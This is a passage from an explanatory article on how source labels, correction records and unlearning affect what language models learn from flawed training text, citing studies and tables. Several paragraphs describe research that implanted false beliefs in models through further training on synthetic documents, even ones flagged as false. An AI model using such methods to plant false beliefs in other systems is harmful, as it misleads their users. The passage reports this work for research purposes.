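where $u$ is the label and the rest is the same as in ordinary training. The last step is important. A model that saw labels throughout training scored 5.4 points lower than an ordinary model when the researchers tested both without labels.

Labels make prediction easier even when they don't help a model find the truth. Suppose nine newspapers always write "the fire killed twelve" and one always writes "the fire killed two". Without labels, the lowest possible average loss on the number is about 0.33. Labels lower it to nearly zero, because the model can learn which newspaper writes which number. But the model can reach that loss without working out which newspaper is right, or which number to give when a user asks about the fire without naming a newspaper.

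### Storing useful facts among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found in *Physics of Language Models* that a label can greatly increase how much a model learns from good text in a poor corpus. They trained small models on short biographies of invented people, with facts such as a birthday and an employer. An eighth of the text was about the people the models were tested on. The rest was about people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, so large that few appeared more than once.

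This junk cut the amount that models stored about the people in the test by a factor of 20, although each fact about them still appeared 100 times. When the researchers put a special token before every useful biography, the amount fell only by a factor of 2. When they used the token and each fact appeared 300 times, the models stored as much as models trained without junk did after 100 appearances.

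The models were given no explicit signal that the token marked better text. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can identify on their own which websites are rich in knowledge, and they recommend adding domain names to all training documents.

However, the useful biographies were no more accurate than the junk. The only difference was that their facts recurred more often, and no biography contradicted another. The experiment therefore shows that a label can help a model learn facts that recur, but copied errors recur too. Labeling a propaganda site that repeated one story in thousands of articles might help a model learn that story as much as labeling an encyclopedia would help it learn facts.

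The researchers also tried junk data about only 1,000 people, so the same facts appeared repeatedly. This did not reduce what the models learned about the people in the test. Forty copies of a fire report are therefore unlikely to reduce what a model learns about unrelated subjects, though they may affect its answer about the fire.

### Savings in training data

Gao and colleagues tested labels on ordinary web text, with models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with labels averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for one trained without them. The model without labels needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so labels reduced the data needed by a third. They found gains at every model size and with three different corpora.

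Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well. So did a short description of the topic, such as "technology leader biography", though having another model write these descriptions took about as much computing time as the training itself. The benefit therefore seems to come from seeing which documents belong together, and doesn't depend on recognising a name like The New York Times. A model could still learn from a random string that one group of documents is more accurate, as in the earlier experiments with tags, but Gao and colleagues did not test this. They suggest labels may lead a model to give more weight to useful sources, or may help it organise what it learns.

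Adding a label to the prompt also affected the model's answers. On commonsense questions, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 with no address, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made toxic text less likely. Labels can therefore give users some control over a model if they choose a suitable label.

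### Which labels help, and when

Later studies found that the benefit depends on the label and the prompt. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. Putting the full web address before each document reduced the data needed by 40%, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples before each question. When the prompt contained only the question, the model trained with addresses averaged 46.9 and the one trained without them averaged 46.7. The researchers found no improvement with the schedule Gao and colleagues had used, possibly because their data and testing software were different.

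Labels giving the page's educational score, rounded to a whole number, did not help either. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then compared these rough labels with more detailed ones.

| Label before each document | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Educational score, rounded to a whole number | 46.6 |
| Educational score, to one decimal place | 47.3 |
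| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in a model's own words | 47.3 |

The detailed labels helped, but combining the web address with the detailed score gave no lasting benefit. This is a little discouraging for anyone who wants to label every page with its source, date and correction status, though neither study tested dates or corrections.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the weak results with short prompts. The researchers trained models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, with and without labels showing which grammar had produced each string. The models then had to continue unlabelled strings. Given five symbols, a model trained without labels continued 81% of strings correctly, while one trained with full labels got none right.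 Given 25 symbols, both scored over 80%.

The labelled model had apparently learned to depend on the label instead of working out the grammar from a few symbols. Training on real web text doesn't seem to cause such a severe failure, since the labelled model in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* did no worse than the ordinary one on short prompts. But the weakness could still matter, because most questions to a chatbot are short and name no source.

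Full web addresses can also preserve errors that editors have corrected in a news article. Fan and colleagues note that the end of an address often summarises the page, which makes the text easier to predict. Many news addresses contain the original headline, and editors often leave the address unchanged when they correct the article so that links keep working. A label ending in "factory-fire-kills-twelve" could therefore appear before a report with a corrected death toll. Using only the domain name avoids this, and in Gao's experiments it worked about as well as the full address.

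A domain name also identifies the site that hosts a story, which may not be where the story came from. Forty newspapers that reprinted the agency's report would have forty different labels, so the copies might look even more independent than they would without labels. Each label would need to name the agency too.

### Whether labels make models more truthful

None of these studies tested models on disputed claims. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts a model stored, Higuchi and colleagues used artificial grammars, and the two studies by Fan and colleagues tested general knowledge, reasoning and language.

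Only Gao and colleagues tested truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, their model scored 38.5 with labels and 35.2 without. The difference is equivalent to about 27 of the 817 questions and comes from one training run of each model, so it could be chance. An ordinary model trained on more text and another trained on more strictly filtered text each scored 37.8, so most of the gain isn't specific to labels.

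*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a kind of test that could settle this. Its proposal concerns documents in a prompt, but researchers could adapt it to training. They would give a model a verified update, a plausible false update, or too little evidence to decide, and ask the same question in each case. They would also vary the source and date without changing the possible answers. They would count how often the model changed its answer when it should have and how often it did so when it shouldn't have. The second count is essential because a model that changed its answer after every update would score perfectly on the first.

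### Where correction records exist

A publisher's name doesn't show whether the publisher still stands by a text. That requires a correction record, which identifies the original text, what changed, who changed it and when. Some institutions already publish these records in a form that software can read:

- Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers, distributes the Retraction Watch database of retracted papers and the reasons for their retraction.
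- EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal website, links its acts to their consolidated versions.
- The RFC Editor publishes errata to Internet standards as structured data and marks the ones that reviewers have verified.

Gracia proposes that dataset builders give each document a field that points to any correction. Most of this information is already available for scientific papers. OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers he looked up.

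About 3% of Gracia's matches by title and year led to another publication of the same work, which the journal may not have retracted. Matching by identifier should be safer. Corrections to EU law are easier to apply in one respect, because 5,445 of the 5,673 he extracted give both the old and new wording, so software could make those changes automatically.

News has no comparable register, and most corrections are written in ordinary prose. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to software, includes a field for corrections, but newspapers don't have to use it. News agencies send corrections to their subscribers, but not to websites that copied the story from a subscriber.

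A developer could build a partial record of corrections by comparing successive crawls of the same page. This would include errors that editors had fixed without telling readers. But software might confuse a correction with an update, such as a rising death toll. If the developer had already grouped reprints, as *Southern Newswires* did, they could apply a news agency's correction to the whole group, including copies from newspapers that never changed their pages.

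### One correction, three choices

The French version of the EU's road transport directive, 2002/15/EC, for example, required employers to keep working-time records for one year instead of two. A developer who has both the uncorrected text in a corpus and the correction record has three choices.

The first is to drop the document, which is usually not worth doing to fix one number. It removes one copy of the error along with every other article of the directive, nearly all of them presumably correct. Copies on other websites would remain, and the model might then learn the directive mainly from them.

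The developer could instead replace the text with the consolidated version, so that the model would learn "two years". This is probably best for a model meant to state current law. But the consolidated version also includes later amendments, so the corpus would lose the law as it stood in 2002. A lawyer defending an employer who threw records away after a year might need to know exactly what the published text said. Changing only the corrected words would preserve more history, and the developer could keep the old wording in a separate file that the model never trains on.

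The last option is to keep the original and add a notice, such as "A corrigendum changed 'one year' to 'two years' in Article 9(b)." This preserves the full history in the training text, but it also repeats the error and works only if the model learns from the notice.

A retracted paper usually leaves a developer with fewer options, because the journal often provides no corrected version. If the paper was retracted because its data were invented, dropping it loses little. If it was retracted over an authorship dispute, the findings may be sound, and dropping it could remove the only report of a useful experiment. A duplicate publication is easier to drop, since the other copy still contains the results. The developer should check the reason for a retraction before deleting the paper, but notices often give several reasons or describe them vaguely.

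### Why a notice can fail in training

Gracia's larger models nearly always chose the corrected passage when the prompt included a correction label, which a model can use while answering. In training, a model processes the notice and the wrong passage together, but must later answer with neither in its context. Each training step on that passage makes the wrong words more likely after the words that precede them, and some of that effect may remain without the notice.

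In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) further trained language models on documents that described a claim and flagged it as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. When asked who would win a race between Sheeran and an ordinary runner, the models predicted that he would win "by a massive margin", according to Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*.

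The researchers also tried adding the right answer, such as a statement that Noah Lyles had won the race, which is closer to what a corrigendum does. The models still expressed belief in the false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports similar results for documents that researchers wrote to implant false facts in models. Some versions began with a warning that the document was synthetic and false, and others also listed which details were wrong. In training, the warnings weakened the models' belief only when the facts were outrageous. Yet when the researchers put the documents in a prompt and asked whether to trust them, the models easily recognised that they were false.

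The wording of the notice may matter. A LessWrong user, gabeorosan, tested several versions in an informal experiment. A flat statement that the document was false had little effect, but a denial of similar length from a credible expert lowered belief significantly. The user suspects that models learn better from denials that resemble those already in their training data. If so, an ordinary newspaper correction might work better than a technical label, though one informal experiment is weak evidence.

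These experiments used further training on documents about a few false claims, which is very different from including one correction notice among billions of pages. Nobody seems to have measured how official correction notices affect models in pretraining. Until someone does, replacing the wrong words is safer than adding a notice, at least where a corrected version exists. A developer who wants to keep the original could exclude the wrong passage from the loss, as Gao and colleagues did with their labels. The model would still process the passage as context but wouldn't be trained to predict it, though this would also need testing.

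### Removing a claim from a trained model

Some corrections come after a model has finished training. Retraining a large model to fix one claim would be far too expensive, so researchers have tried machine unlearning, which is further training to remove particular knowledge. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested this on claims from computer science papers, medical papers and 91 retracted papers, using two fairly small models, OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion.

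One of their methods, gradient difference, changes the parameters $\theta$ like this:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, w_f \nabla L_{\text{forget}} - \eta\, w_r \nabla L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first change raises the loss on answers the model should forget, and the second lowers it on answers the model should keep. The weights $w_f$ and $w_r$ set the balance between them, and $\eta$ is the step size. Another method, negative preference optimisation, lowers the probability of an unwanted answer below its level in the original model. The researchers combined it with the same kind of training on answers to keep.

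They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims and used only one set to remove them. If the removal erased the claims themselves, scores on both sets should fall. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the retracted papers, counting an answer as correct if it matched the retracted claim. The last two columns measure damage to other knowledge.

| Model and method | Questions used for removal | Other questions on the same claims | Claims from papers they cited | MMLU |
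|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before removal | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| OLMo, preference method | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama, before removal | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama, preference method | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |

Gradient difference roughly halved OLMo's score on the questions used for removal but lowered its score on the other questions by only 6 points. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular question-answer pairs and leave the underlying claim in the model.

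The preference method did affect both sets of questions in Llama, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, the test of academic and professional knowledge, by nearly 14 points. When the researchers used the other set of questions for the removal, the MMLU score fell by about 8 points, and the score on the questions left out still dropped by almost half. So the damage depends a lot on which questions are used for the removal, and a developer couldn't easily predict it.

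Even the low score of 12.8% is not clear evidence of forgetting. Each question had only a few possible answers, such as true or false, so a model guessing at random should score at least about 25%. Llama had probably learned to avoid the old answer, or its replies no longer fitted the format. For a retracted paper, avoiding the old answer can create a new error. If a journal retracts a study that found a drug effective, the study no longer supports that claim, but the retraction doesn't show that the drug is ineffective. A model that switches its answer from "true" to "false" is still making an unsupported claim.

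The results for retracted papers also warrant some caution because the paper is inconsistent about whether these runs changed all of a model's parameters or only a small added set. Nobody knows whether larger models would respond better. For a chatbot with web access, retrieving the correction is more promising, as it was for several of the claims that Full Fact checked.

### Who decides that a claim is corrected

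All these remedies require someone to decide that a text is wrong. This is easy for the road transport directive, because the institutions that issued the law also issued the correction. The decision is harder for a newspaper or journal, since admitting an error can damage its reputation. If a dataset accepted only publishers' own corrections, a publisher that never admitted mistakes would appear to have made none. Developers therefore shouldn't count a source's corrections against it.

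Governments can also use corrections to put pressure on publishers. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods lets ministers order people to post correction notices next to statements that the ministers consider false. A developer whose software applied every official correction would let ministers edit the corpus. Letting AI companies decide which corrections to apply isn't much better, because their corpora are secret and outsiders couldn't see what they had deleted.

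A record that names its issuer and gives a reason would reduce this problem. A developer could apply EU corrigenda automatically but treat a minister's order only as evidence of what the minister claims. Others could use the same records differently.

In an open dispute, such as the one over the origin of COVID-19, there may be no correct wording to substitute. A useful record would list each institution's view with its date, stated basis and level of confidence. It would also note where one institution relied on another's intelligence, so that readers don't count the same evidence twice.

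Recording disagreement can make a weak position look respectable. *ConflictScore* (2026), which introduces a measure of how models handle conflicting documents, acknowledges a version of this problem. The measure treats all documents equally, so it can't distinguish a dispute between credible sources from one that exists only because a conspiracy website disagrees. Asking a model to first judge the documents' trustworthiness raised its TruthfulQA score from 85.03 to 85.19, a gain of about one question.

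Someone therefore has to judge which disagreements deserve a record and how strong the evidence is on each side. That judgment can be wrong too, but a record lets people see it and keeps the material they would need to challenge it. In 2020, The Washington Post called the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory "debunked", and in 2021 it withdrew the word. A developer who had deleted every page about the idea because of the Post's original wording would then have had to find those pages again.
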